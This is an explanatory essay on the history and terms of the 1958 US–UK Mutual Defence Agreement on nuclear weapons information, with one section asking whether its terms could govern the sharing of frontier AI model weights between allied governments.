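# The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement: sharing nuclear weapons design information, and whether its terms could govern the sharing of frontier AI weights

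## What is the agreement, and why is it compared with sharing AI models?

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement (the Agreement) is a treaty under which the United States and the United Kingdom exchange secret information about nuclear weapons and naval reactors, and some of the materials and equipment used in them. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and British diplomat Samuel Hood signed it on 3 July 1958, according to the Department of Energy's *US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement Marks 60 Years* (2018). It took effect on 4 August. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 before sharing resumed, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The mutual defense agreement*.

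The treaty is still in force. The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country, and says it has been amended ten times since 1958. The latest amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

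The Department of Energy divides today's cooperation into three fields: atomic weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval nuclear propulsion. In the first, the two countries support each other's current and future warheads and maintain the experiments, computer modelling, engineering and production skills behind them. Threat reduction means keeping nuclear material away from non-state groups and preparing against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Naval propulsion covers the reactors that drive submarines and, since the 2024 amendment, other naval vessels. The 1958 text does not mention threat reduction by name. That work was already well under way when the two governments wrote it into the agreement in 2024, as the Department of Energy had listed it in 2018. In the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), they added a sentence recording their understanding that the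 older purposes include it.

### Design information, nuclear material and finished weapons

A state needs a working design and fissile material to build a warhead. The Agreement has different rules for designs, fissile material and finished weapons.

Design information means the drawings, specifications, calculations and test results that help a state design or build a nuclear warhead. An earlier and narrower agreement, the UK government's *Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955), shows how this differs from other information about weapons. The US law printed in its annex allowed American officials to tell an ally about the external characteristics of their weapons: size, weight and shape, explosive yield and effects, and the systems that deliver them. Officials had to withhold even these facts if they would reveal anything important about the design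 or fabrication of the nuclear components. An air force can use such information to work out whether a bomb fits its aircraft and what it will destroy, but not to build one.

Three years later the governments went beyond that limit. Article II of the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) commits each side to exchange classified information about atomic weapons when this is necessary to improve the other's "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability". The supplying government decides, after consultation, whether it is necessary. The current text calls the supplier the "originating Party" and the receiver the "recipient Party".

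Special nuclear material is the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon. The US definition, reprinted in the UK government's 1955 text, names plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and lets the regulator add other materials. Enrichment raises the share of the useful isotope. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and separating it takes large, costly plants. Plutonium has to be produced in a reactor. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal analysis, observes that the basic physics has been public since its discovery, but engineering the technology still requires materials that the public mostly cannot get. A good design is therefore little use to most people who might steal it, but very useful to a government that already has the material.

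Article V forbids either government to transfer atomic weapons under the Agreement. The UK government's 1958 text defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes the means of transport where it is separable, so a bomber does not count as part of the bomb it carries. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, which British ministers laid before Parliament in 2024, the Agreement does not provide for the transfer of control over such weapons either. Britain can, however, receive non-nuclear parts, which are specially designed warhead parts that contain no special nuclear material.

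Sharing information also differs from transferring material because both countries have the information afterwards. A kilogram of uranium leaves one country's stock and enters the other's. Officials can weigh it, price it and send it back, and the UK government's 1958 text provides for this. The United States sells agreed amounts of uranium for submarine fuel and may buy back what remains after reprocessing. The text has no equivalent procedure for a shared drawing or for what the recipient's engineers learned from it.

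### Restricted Data

The US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946, replaced in 1954 and amended in 1958, controls nuclear knowledge through a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The category extends well beyond weapon design, into power reactor technology.

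Because the definition covers "all" data on the subject, information is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret". The Department's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that the rules are this strict because nuclear weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread called for extraordinary measures.

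A companion category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret despite its name. It holds information, mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, that the authorities have moved out of Restricted Data because they can protect it adequately as ordinary defence information. Under the 1954 Act, the United States may share it with another country only through a formal agreement for cooperation. Britain marks its equivalent information "ATOMIC". The UK government's 2024 text uses the term Atomic Information for both American categories and the British one.

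An American weapon designer who wants to show a drawing to a British colleague thus needs a legal exception, and the Agreement supplies it. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, put it this way to a House of Lords committee, in evidence that the International Agreements Committee published as *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024): the treaty existed in the first instance to permit derogations from the Atomic Energy Act. (He cited the 1946 version. The treaty itself cites that of 1954, as amended.)

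### Who does the work

The 1958 treaty names the two countries' atomic agencies at the time, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The US Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, and the UK Ministry of Defence are now responsible for the agencies' weapons work. The British Secretary of State for Defence is accountable for the treaty.

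According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, most of the scientific exchange takes place one level down, between three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). AWE designs and manufactures the British warheads. It has about 9,000 employees, most of its work happens at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, and the Ministry of Defence has owned it since July 2021. The laboratories and AWE deal with each other directly. Sandia Lab News (2024) reported that a deputy director of Sandia and AWE's executive director for engineering had signed a document setting out how their two organisations collaborate.

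Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, is designing the W93, a possible new American warhead for submarines, while Britain works on a replacement for its own. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, called the two a "separate but parallel effort", according to the laboratory. Each country builds its own warhead but knows a good deal about the other's. Pitt-Rashid told the International Agreements Committee that scientists value this exchange because very few people are qualified for such work, so a second community that can look at a problem afresh is hard to replace.

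### Model weights and frontier models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which the model processes large amounts of text and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the weights determine how the model prioritises different aspects of its input, and they hold what it has learned. Running a model also requires the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can handle), a description of the model's architecture, and working code, as listed in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Anyone who has these, the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

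A frontier model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. The trained weights are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, that file takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

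A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so every frontier model eventually stops being one. Belfield defines frontier models by the amount of computing used in training and by possible risks to national security, while *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI have used nuclear history, adopts a definition based on capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Capability is the more useful measure here because an ally cares about what a model can do and cares little about how much computing was used to train it.

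Governments are already concerned about what such models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also describes AI agents that find unknown software flaws, which defenders can repair early or attackers can exploit. An allied government may therefore want a frontier model both to test how dangerous it is and to use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are responsible for testing.

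### Three kinds of access

"Access to a model" can mean very different things, and much of the confusion in current disputes over what allies should get comes from treating them as the same.

A government may use the model over a network, sending questions to the supplier's computers, which run the model and return answers. Researchers call this hosted access. The weights never leave the supplier, which can record the questions, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. A defence ministry that uses the model this way depends on the supplier and exposes its questions to it.

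Alternatively, the supplier may install a copy on hardware in the allied country, perhaps inside a government data centre, and keep control of it. The weights stay encrypted, the supplier holds the keys, and its staff or software control who may run the model and in which version. The government's questions can remain on its own premises. This arrangement splits custody, in the sense of physical possession together with the power to decide on use, because the ally has the machine but the supplier can switch the model off. If someone defeats the protections and extracts the weights, the supplier has in effect handed over the file.

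The government may instead receive the weights file itself, which would let it run the model without asking, retrain it for its own purposes, remove safeguards and make further copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes possession of the weights as the ability to use, modify and potentially misuse a model "without the original developers' oversight". Giving the file to one government is still much more limited than putting it on the internet for everyone, as developers of "open-weight" models do, because a government could in principle keep the file as secret as a warhead drawing.

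### The reason for the comparison

The comparison with the Agreement mainly concerns this last case. In 1958 the American lead in warheads rested partly on design information that Britain wanted and that the United States could not take back once British scientists had read it. The lead of the country with the best AI models rests partly on weights that its allies may want, and it cannot take those back either once someone else has a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights to the public at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the recipient is a single government, because the supplier cannot be sure that every copy has been deleted.

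Others have compared the two kinds of secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses protecting weights together with the danger of leaked nuclear designs. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. Belfield models two of his proposed institutions on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. These comparisons all draw on efforts to limit who has dangerous technology. The Agreement differs because a state that had the secret chose to share it with one other government, while trying to keep it from everyone else.

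Some research on nuclear cooperation comes closer to that problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses a 2024 study by Ding of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more sharing depended on close technical cooperation and trust, because each side risked exposing its own sensitive information. His cases involve making rivals' weapons safer, whereas the Agreement helped an ally make better weapons. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership in which allies would train frontier models jointly. The Agreement did not set up a joint warhead programme of that kind, and Britain continued to design and build its own warheads.

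## Why did the United States stop sharing in 1946 and resume in 1958?

In August 1943 Britain merged its nuclear weapons project, code-named Tube Alloys, into the American Manhattan Project, on terms that President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill approved at Quebec. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, each side promised never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without the other's consent. Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson stated his government's agreement at a meeting in the Pentagon, according to the US Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945).

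The Quebec terms were less generous on information. Only the members of a new Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate technical advisers were entitled to know everything. Scientists could talk freely to colleagues working on the same part of the research. The committee would approve exchanges about the design, construction and operation of large plants case by case, if they helped to finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

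None of this covered military collaboration after the war. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The quotation comes from *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a secret history that Arneson, the Secretary of State's adviser on atomic energy, apparently wrote for a summit in December 1953. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when the British mentioned the Hyde Park agreement that June, American officials could not find their copy.

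Skinner argues in *The Development of Nuclear Military Strategy and Anglo-American Relations, 1939–1958* (2019) that the two governments had no special atomic partnership during the war and cooperated only on science and resources. The clause on large plants supports his argument. The consent clause is harder to reconcile with it, because that clause gave Britain a veto over the use of an American weapon.

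### The refusal of early 1946

The Truman administration stopped helping the British programme several months before Congress banned such help. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". According to Arneson, officials then tried to turn it into a detailed agreement but ran into two difficulties. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, and the Americans feared that publicity would upset talks then under way on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, and the American negotiators doubted that such plants should be built in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

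In April 1946 the British proposed to avoid a treaty by writing the terms into the committee's minutes. The Americans refused, with Canadian support, because this, like a treaty, would change the basis of cooperation and they would have to report it. Acheson told the president in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) that the argument had come down to what "full and effective cooperation" meant, and that Attlee was urging King to take a strong position.

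According to Arneson's summary, Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help in catching up. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily over raw materials, where they gained, but much less where Britain would gain. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. He said nobody had told him it meant supplying designs for a plutonium plant, and he had not signed on that understanding.

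### What Congress did, and what it did not know

Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill, introduced in December 1945, was mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme at home. Scientists liked its liberal treatment of research. On 16 February 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected, and that the police had arrested 22 people. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told McMahon's committee in closed session that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the project to Soviet agents.

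The more conservative members responded by tightening the bill. They changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added a category called Restricted Data, with penalties up to death for passing it on. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote and the House passed it by 265 to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made no exception for wartime partners. Its statement of purpose included the reciprocal sharing of information on practical industrial uses, but only on a condition that nobody could meet soon. According to the US Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), Dean Acheson told the British and Canadians that even information on industrial uses could not be exchanged until Congress had declared, by joint resolution, that effective and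 enforceable safeguards against destructive use existed.

Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that opinion in Washington at the time ranged from people who believed that the United States alone possessed the secret of the bomb to people who knew that only technical and industrial barriers remained. The second group was closer to the truth about Britain, because British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and took home what they knew. The Act could slow them down by withholding later American results and plant designs, but it could not stop Britain from building a bomb.

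Congress passed the Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had approved on his own authority and the Senate had never seen. At the same meeting in February 1947, six months after the Act became law, Acheson was still discussing what the three governments would do "if it became necessary" to tell the relevant committees of Congress about the wartime arrangements. Britain first published the text in 1954, as a command paper listed in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

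McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that he would never have promoted such an Act if he had seen the agreement. He may have meant it, but his colleagues' behaviour casts doubt on the claim. In 1947, leading members of the new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the programme, discussed the wartime agreements with the State Department and backed a plan to get rid of them.

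### Uranium and the modus vivendi

The United States reopened talks in late 1947 because it was short of uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, but Britain had no large plants yet and was stockpiling far more than it could use. The US Department of State decided neither to make economic aid to Europe conditional on uranium nor to offer information in exchange for ore. It cleared its negotiating aims with the Joint Committee, including the Republican senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who gave an "entirely sympathetic response", according to a US Department of State telegram of December 1947.

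The result, dated 7 January 1948, is known as the modus vivendi, or provisional working arrangement. Two weeks later Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, described its terms to the Joint Committee. His *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948) is unusually frank about how much better the United States had done. Britain gave up its right of consent to the use of the bomb. The United States received the whole output of the Belgian Congo for two years and 250 tons of ore already on its way to Britain. It also received a claim on most of a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons, although the British had arrived with instructions not to ship any of it.

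Britain gained an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, within the limits of each country's laws. A subcommittee would judge each proposed exchange by whether it promoted American national security under the 1946 Act. Lovett told the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give". The exchange still excluded weapon design, and Arneson concedes that even in the nine areas the Americans were more restrictive in practice than the British wanted.

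Lovett also liked the legal form of the modus vivendi. It was a minute of a committee meeting, so his lawyers thought it did not need the Senate's approval, yet it was less mysterious than the wartime papers. The drawback for the British was that it could not override the Act, which only Congress could change.

### The talks of 1949–50 and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs

By 1949 the ore allocations were about to expire, and officials sought a broader agreement. The US Department of State did not intend to repeat the secrecy of 1943. Its memorandum of 17 May, *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949), recommended consulting congressional leaders early, determining whether Congress would have to act formally and in public, and getting the Joint Committee's approval before any final agreement.

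The United States offered to make American-built bombs available to Britain if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain could have had weapons well before its own target date of late 1952, though most of the components would have stayed in North America until they were needed under war plans. The British government refused, arguing that a first-class power could not depend on others for such an important weapon. It then offered to limit its programme, rather than give it up, in return for American bombs.

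On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and had passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. The proposal was abandoned soon afterwards. The arrest gave its opponents an argument that was hard to answer, though Hickenlooper, Vandenberg and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had already objected before it. A similar case followed in 1951, when Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had attended the Combined Policy Committee meeting of February 1947, defected to Moscow.

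Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, but this did not restore cooperation. Four weeks later the United States tested a true thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, in which the fusion of light atoms greatly increases the explosive power. Britain was again years behind, and the Joint Committee saw little to gain from an exchange.

### The 1954 Act and the agreement of June 1955

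Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, regarded the 1946 Act as shameful treatment of an ally and told Congress that it was obsolete. The Soviet test of a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 strengthened his case. In December he met Churchill in Bermuda, where they discussed the possibility of British bombers carrying American bombs in wartime. The Royal Air Force would need to know the bombs' weight and shape and how they fell, but the Act made all of this Restricted Data.

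Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954 to solve roughly that problem. The new version let American officials share such external details for defence planning, training and judging enemy capabilities, but they still could not share anything about design.

The agreement of June 1955 put these permissions into effect between the US and UK. Each government decided for itself what information the other needed. The recipient could use the information only for defence plans in their mutual interest, so Britain could not lawfully use American information to improve its warheads. The UK government's text also ruled out any transfer of atomic weapons or special nuclear material, and let the supplier specify which categories of people could see an item.

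The administration went a little further in June 1956, when it agreed to give Britain technology for submarine reactors. The Joint Committee doubted that the 1954 Act allowed this and questioned whether British security met the standards of 1955. In a letter to Eisenhower of 27 July, the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, attributed the dispute to "honest differences of opinion" about the Act and accepted that the negotiators had relied in good faith on the Attorney General's advice (Anderson 1956). With an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. He revived part of it in a directive of February 1957, which led to Royal Navy officers studying the American submarine programme.

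### From Sputnik to the declaration of October 1957

By then the two governments had been through a much worse quarrel. In October 1956 Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and American pressure forced it to stop. The new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March 1957 to repair relations. They discussed basing American missiles in Britain and trading submarine reactor technology for information on Calder Hall, the British nuclear power station that had opened the year before.

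On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American public had taken its technological lead for granted, and the launch suggested that Soviet rockets might soon reach American cities. Six days later Macmillan, at the suggestion of his ambassador in Washington, wrote to Eisenhower urging that the two countries pool their resources. The same day a reactor caught fire at Windscale, where Britain made its plutonium. Macmillan feared that opponents of cooperation would use the accident against him, and he had spare copies of the accident report destroyed.

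Macmillan flew to Washington for talks that ended on 25 October with a joint statement, the Declaration of Common Purpose. Eisenhower promised in it to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that British and American scientists could work closely together. The two leaders also set up a study group on nuclear cooperation under Strauss, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Sir Edwin Plowden, head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The choice of Strauss mattered because he had opposed the British in 1949, and working with Plowden helped to change his mind.

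The British asked for the weight, dimensions, firing sequences and safety features of American weapons, so that they could fit American warheads to their own bombers and to Blue Streak, a missile they were developing. This would save millions of pounds, and Britain would not have to keep testing if other countries agreed to stop. The Americans had not decided what to give. Secretary of State Dulles worried about how other allies would react. Strauss thought that Congress would reject any open proposal to hand over hydrogen bomb secrets, so he advised drafting the amendments vaguely enough to give the president the authority to share them without provoking the Joint Committee.

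Well-timed British progress on the hydrogen bomb also helped. Britain's first attempts, in the Pacific in the early summer of 1957, had failed, but a test called Grapple X worked on 8 November, two weeks after the declaration. Another test in April 1958 drew most of its yield from fusion.

### The debate in Congress

Eisenhower met congressional leaders on 3 December 1957 and asked for discretion to cooperate with all NATO allies. He won over Carl Durham, who now chaired the Joint Committee. Anderson opposed the plan outright but had little support. Strauss sent draft amendments on 27 January 1958, and a subcommittee under Senator John Pastore questioned Pentagon officials for three days.

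Most of the hard questions were about proliferation, since France or West Germany might ask next if the president could give weapon information to any ally. In response, the committee replaced the administration's draft with its own bill, S. 3912, described as an "original committee bill" in US Congress's *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958). The final law allowed the United States to share design information and non-nuclear parts only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain had. This made the relationship more exclusive than the president had requested. The law also required finished American weapons to stay in American custody except in wartime.

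Another dispute was over price. Under one proposal, the United States would have paid $30 a gram for British plutonium that cost $12 a gram to make. The Joint Committee objected, and the treaty left the Atomic Energy Commission to set the price Britain would pay for enriched uranium.

Members of the House wanted to know how they would hear about agreements whose contents were secret. James Ramey, who directed the Joint Committee's staff in those years, describes the answer in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The two Houses could veto military agreements during a waiting period, and Joint Committee members promised to report to the House on the problems involved. Ramey thought secrecy had already prevented free discussion of some important policies, and that the new veto made the difficulty worse because members would have to vote on agreements that few of them could examine.

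Doubts about British security, a major objection in 1950 and 1956, played little part in 1958. The Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in rockets, and Britain had built a hydrogen bomb without help, so the United States had less left to protect through secrecy. The House passed the bill on 19 June, Congress completed it on 30 June, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July. Dulles and Hood signed the Agreement the next day.

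The House of Commons had less say than Congress. According to UK Parliament's record of 8 July, Macmillan explained that the treaty must lie before Congress for thirty sitting days, and George Brown, for the Labour opposition, asked why British members had no equivalent chance to debate it. Brown also warned that, because each government would decide item by item what to hand over, Britain might give away the secrets of Calder Hall and not receive what it had expected from the Americans in return. Macmillan declined to comment until the text was before the House.

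### Competing explanations

Historians disagree about how much British technical success, the Soviet shock and the repair of relations after Suez each contributed to the resumption of sharing in 1958. The order of events rules out the simplest version of each explanation.

Eisenhower promised to change the law when Britain's attempts at a hydrogen bomb had all failed, so its later success cannot explain his promise. That success did help in Congress, where it weakened the argument for secrecy. Timing also weakens the explanation that the change was meant to repair relations after Suez, because the missile talks that Macmillan's government later presented as proof of reconciliation had begun before the crisis. The wish to reconcile may well explain how willing the two leaders were in 1957, but Congress had been the main obstacle for a decade, and senators did not need to be reconciled with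 Macmillan. *Sharing Nuclear Secrets*, a history of the relationship since 1939, treats 1956 to 1958 as one period of rebuilding trust, which fits the two governments better than it fits Congress.

Sputnik comes closest to explaining the timing. Eisenhower had wanted a new law since 1953 but had obtained only a limited one in 1954, and in 1956 the Joint Committee forced him to back down over submarine reactors. Within nine months of Sputnik's launch, the committee that had resisted him for years gave him most of what he asked for. But the launch only sped up a policy that already had supporters.

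Two historians have looked for those supporters below the level of presidents and prime ministers. Ball (2009), in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain*, argues that nobody can understand the high politics without understanding the ties between the armed forces, especially the two air forces. For example, the plan to put American bombs on British aircraft created a practical need for information that the law forbade the Americans to share. Baylis describes a coalition of like-minded scientists, officials and politicians in both countries who thought the 1946 Act was a mistake and worked for its repeal. He admits that his evidence for the American members is thin. Helping the British could have meant prison or worse, so few left traces, and he relies on what British officials told him in confidence. But such a network would explain why both governments could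 move from a declaration to a signed treaty in just over eight months.

British technical achievement mainly affected how much information Britain received. At first the Americans planned to discuss only weapons similar to those Britain already had, and to leave hydrogen bombs for later. They changed their minds after the treaty took effect, when British and American designers met in Washington in late August 1958 and compared their work. The Atomic Energy Commission then reported to the Joint Committee that Britain was advanced in both fission and thermonuclear weapons, and that some of its advances would benefit the United States.

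## What information may pass, and who decides?

British and American designers compared their work in late August 1958 under a treaty that had been in force for about three weeks. Three of its provisions, which still apply with some changes, mainly determined what they could tell each other. Article I sets a condition for all cooperation, Article II lists the purposes for which information may pass, and paragraph C of Article V limits what the recipient may do with it. American law adds further steps, some for the treaty as a whole and some for each exchange.

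### The condition in Article I

Under Article I, each government "will" share information, materials and equipment with the other, provided that the originating Party (the supplier) determines that this "will promote and will not constitute an unreasonable risk to its defense and security". This is the current wording, as compiled in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), and it differs from the 1958 wording only in its name for the supplier.

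An American official who applies this test has to find a benefit as well as an acceptable risk. A harmless report that did nothing for American defence would fail. The test concerns only the supplier's own security, so the official does not have to show that the exchange is good for Britain. British officials apply the same test when Britain is the supplier. The test rules out only "unreasonable" risk, so some risk is allowed. The two governments were more optimistic in the preamble, where they recorded their belief that they could share "without risk" to either country. That was probably hard to believe for people who remembered Klaus Fuchs, but Article I does not depend on it.

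Cooperation also lasts only while both countries take part in an international arrangement for their mutual defence and contribute substantially to it. The treaty does not name the arrangement, but President Joe Biden evidently had NATO in mind when he approved the latest amendment. In *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, Biden (2024) agreed with his Secretaries of Defense and Energy that Britain was making such contributions, and linked the cooperation to American interests in the alliance. If Britain left NATO, it would presumably have to point to another arrangement.

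### Who decides what is necessary

Under paragraph A of Article II, the two governments share information that they have "jointly determined" is necessary for one of five purposes: making defence plans, training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them, judging what potential enemies could do with theirs, fitting delivery systems to the weapons they carry, and developing military reactors. Some of these needs would be hard for one government to judge alone. For example, whether a British warhead can survive a flight on an American missile depends on how much the missile shakes and how much shaking the warhead can stand, and at the start each country knows only about its own hardware.

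Under paragraph B, which covers weapon design, the originating Party decides after consulting the other. When Britain is the recipient, it can make its case, but the American finding does not need British agreement.

In one respect this difference is smaller than it looks, because Article I applies to both paragraphs: even if the two governments agree that Britain needs certain data for its defence plans, the United States may still refuse on grounds of risk. Under paragraph B it can also refuse by deciding that Britain does not need the information. British officials would find that decision hard to contest, because only the Americans have seen the information.

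Consultation also requires Britain to reveal weaknesses. To show that an American test result would improve a British warhead, British officials have to explain what they do not understand about the warhead before they know whether they will get anything back. The treaty does not spell this out, but the consultation probably could not work otherwise. The rule does at least apply equally to both countries, since Britain makes the decision when it holds the useful result.

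Paragraph A can cover the inside of a weapon as well as the outside. The 1955 agreement was roughly limited to the outside, but Congress removed that limit in July 1958. According to the notes on section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress struck out the ban on revealing the nuclear components and added design information to what the United States may share for planning, training and delivery systems. A warhead drawing can therefore pass under paragraph A if engineers need it to fit the warhead to a missile. The same drawing might qualify under paragraph B for a different purpose, and Britain would then have less say.

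Because the supplier has so much discretion, the flow of information can change without any amendment to the agreement. NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) concludes that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958. It cites a September 1987 memo to the British Defence Secretary that shows concern about growing dependence on the United States for some parts of the programme.

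### What the recipient may do with it

Article V C limits how the recipient may use what it receives. The original version, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1958), required the recipient to use information and materials "exclusively" for preparing or carrying out defence plans in the two countries' mutual interests, unless both countries agreed on civil uses.

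Taken literally, this would have defeated paragraph B of Article II, because improving a British warhead is not a defence plan, and much the same words in the 1955 agreement had ruled out that use. The negotiators must have assumed that Britain could use information for its warheads if it had received it for that purpose. The current text settles the point with an exception for uses that the Agreement specifically authorises. This exception predates the 2024 amendment, which changed the paragraph containing it only by deleting a comma and the words "by either Party" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom*, 2024).

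The limit matters most for civil industry. A British company that builds power stations may not use American submarine reactor data unless the two governments agree. The treaty does not define "mutual interests", and no court or arbitrator can rule on whether a particular use qualifies. The governments confirmed in 2024 that they would settle all disagreements about the treaty by consulting each other.

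### What the 2024 amendment added

Article II originally covered only classified information. The current version covers Atomic Information and several "other related" categories. These include controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which government rules still restrict, and export-controlled technical data and technology, meaning know-how that may need a licence before it leaves the country.

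The amendment also added two categories of information to Article II that the treaty had mentioned only in its rules on protection. Sensitive Nuclear Technology is unpublished information important to plants that enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make heavy water. Controlled Nuclear Information is unclassified information that the US government protects under two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Paragraph B now also mentions the properties of special nuclear material and the technology for producing and processing it.

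Officials in both countries denied that this was a real expansion. In his letter to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (2024), Biden wrote that the amendment "clarifies" what Article II covers, and the Department of Energy used the same verb. The Ministry of Defence said the changes to Article II updated its terminology. Joe Pitt-Rashid told the International Agreements Committee that many of the lesser amendments modernised the language.

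Going by the text alone, they undersold the change, since Article II did not cover unclassified information in 1958. But nothing in the treaty stopped the governments from sending such material under other arrangements, and Biden described the remaining revisions as matching current policy and practice. Most likely the scientists already exchanged much of this material and now have one legal basis for doing so. That would help in practice, because a file on a single warhead part might contain a secret drawing, a contractor's export-controlled machining method and a restricted plan of the workshop, and the old Article II covered only the drawing.

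Paragraph C of Article II, which is new, requires the originating Party to "apply its internal processes" when it communicates information, in addition to following the rest of the treaty. Neither Biden's letter nor the Ministry of Defence's memorandum mentions this sentence. It probably records existing practice, but if British officials complain that an American review is slow, the Americans can now answer that the treaty requires it. The treaty does not describe the processes, so each government can change its own without asking the other.

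### How American law approves the treaty

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* still bars the United States from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations until effective and enforceable international safeguards exist. Acheson explained this condition to the British and Canadians in 1947, and nobody has met it yet. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act allows exceptions, but it requires an agreement made under section 123, which sets out the steps for approval.

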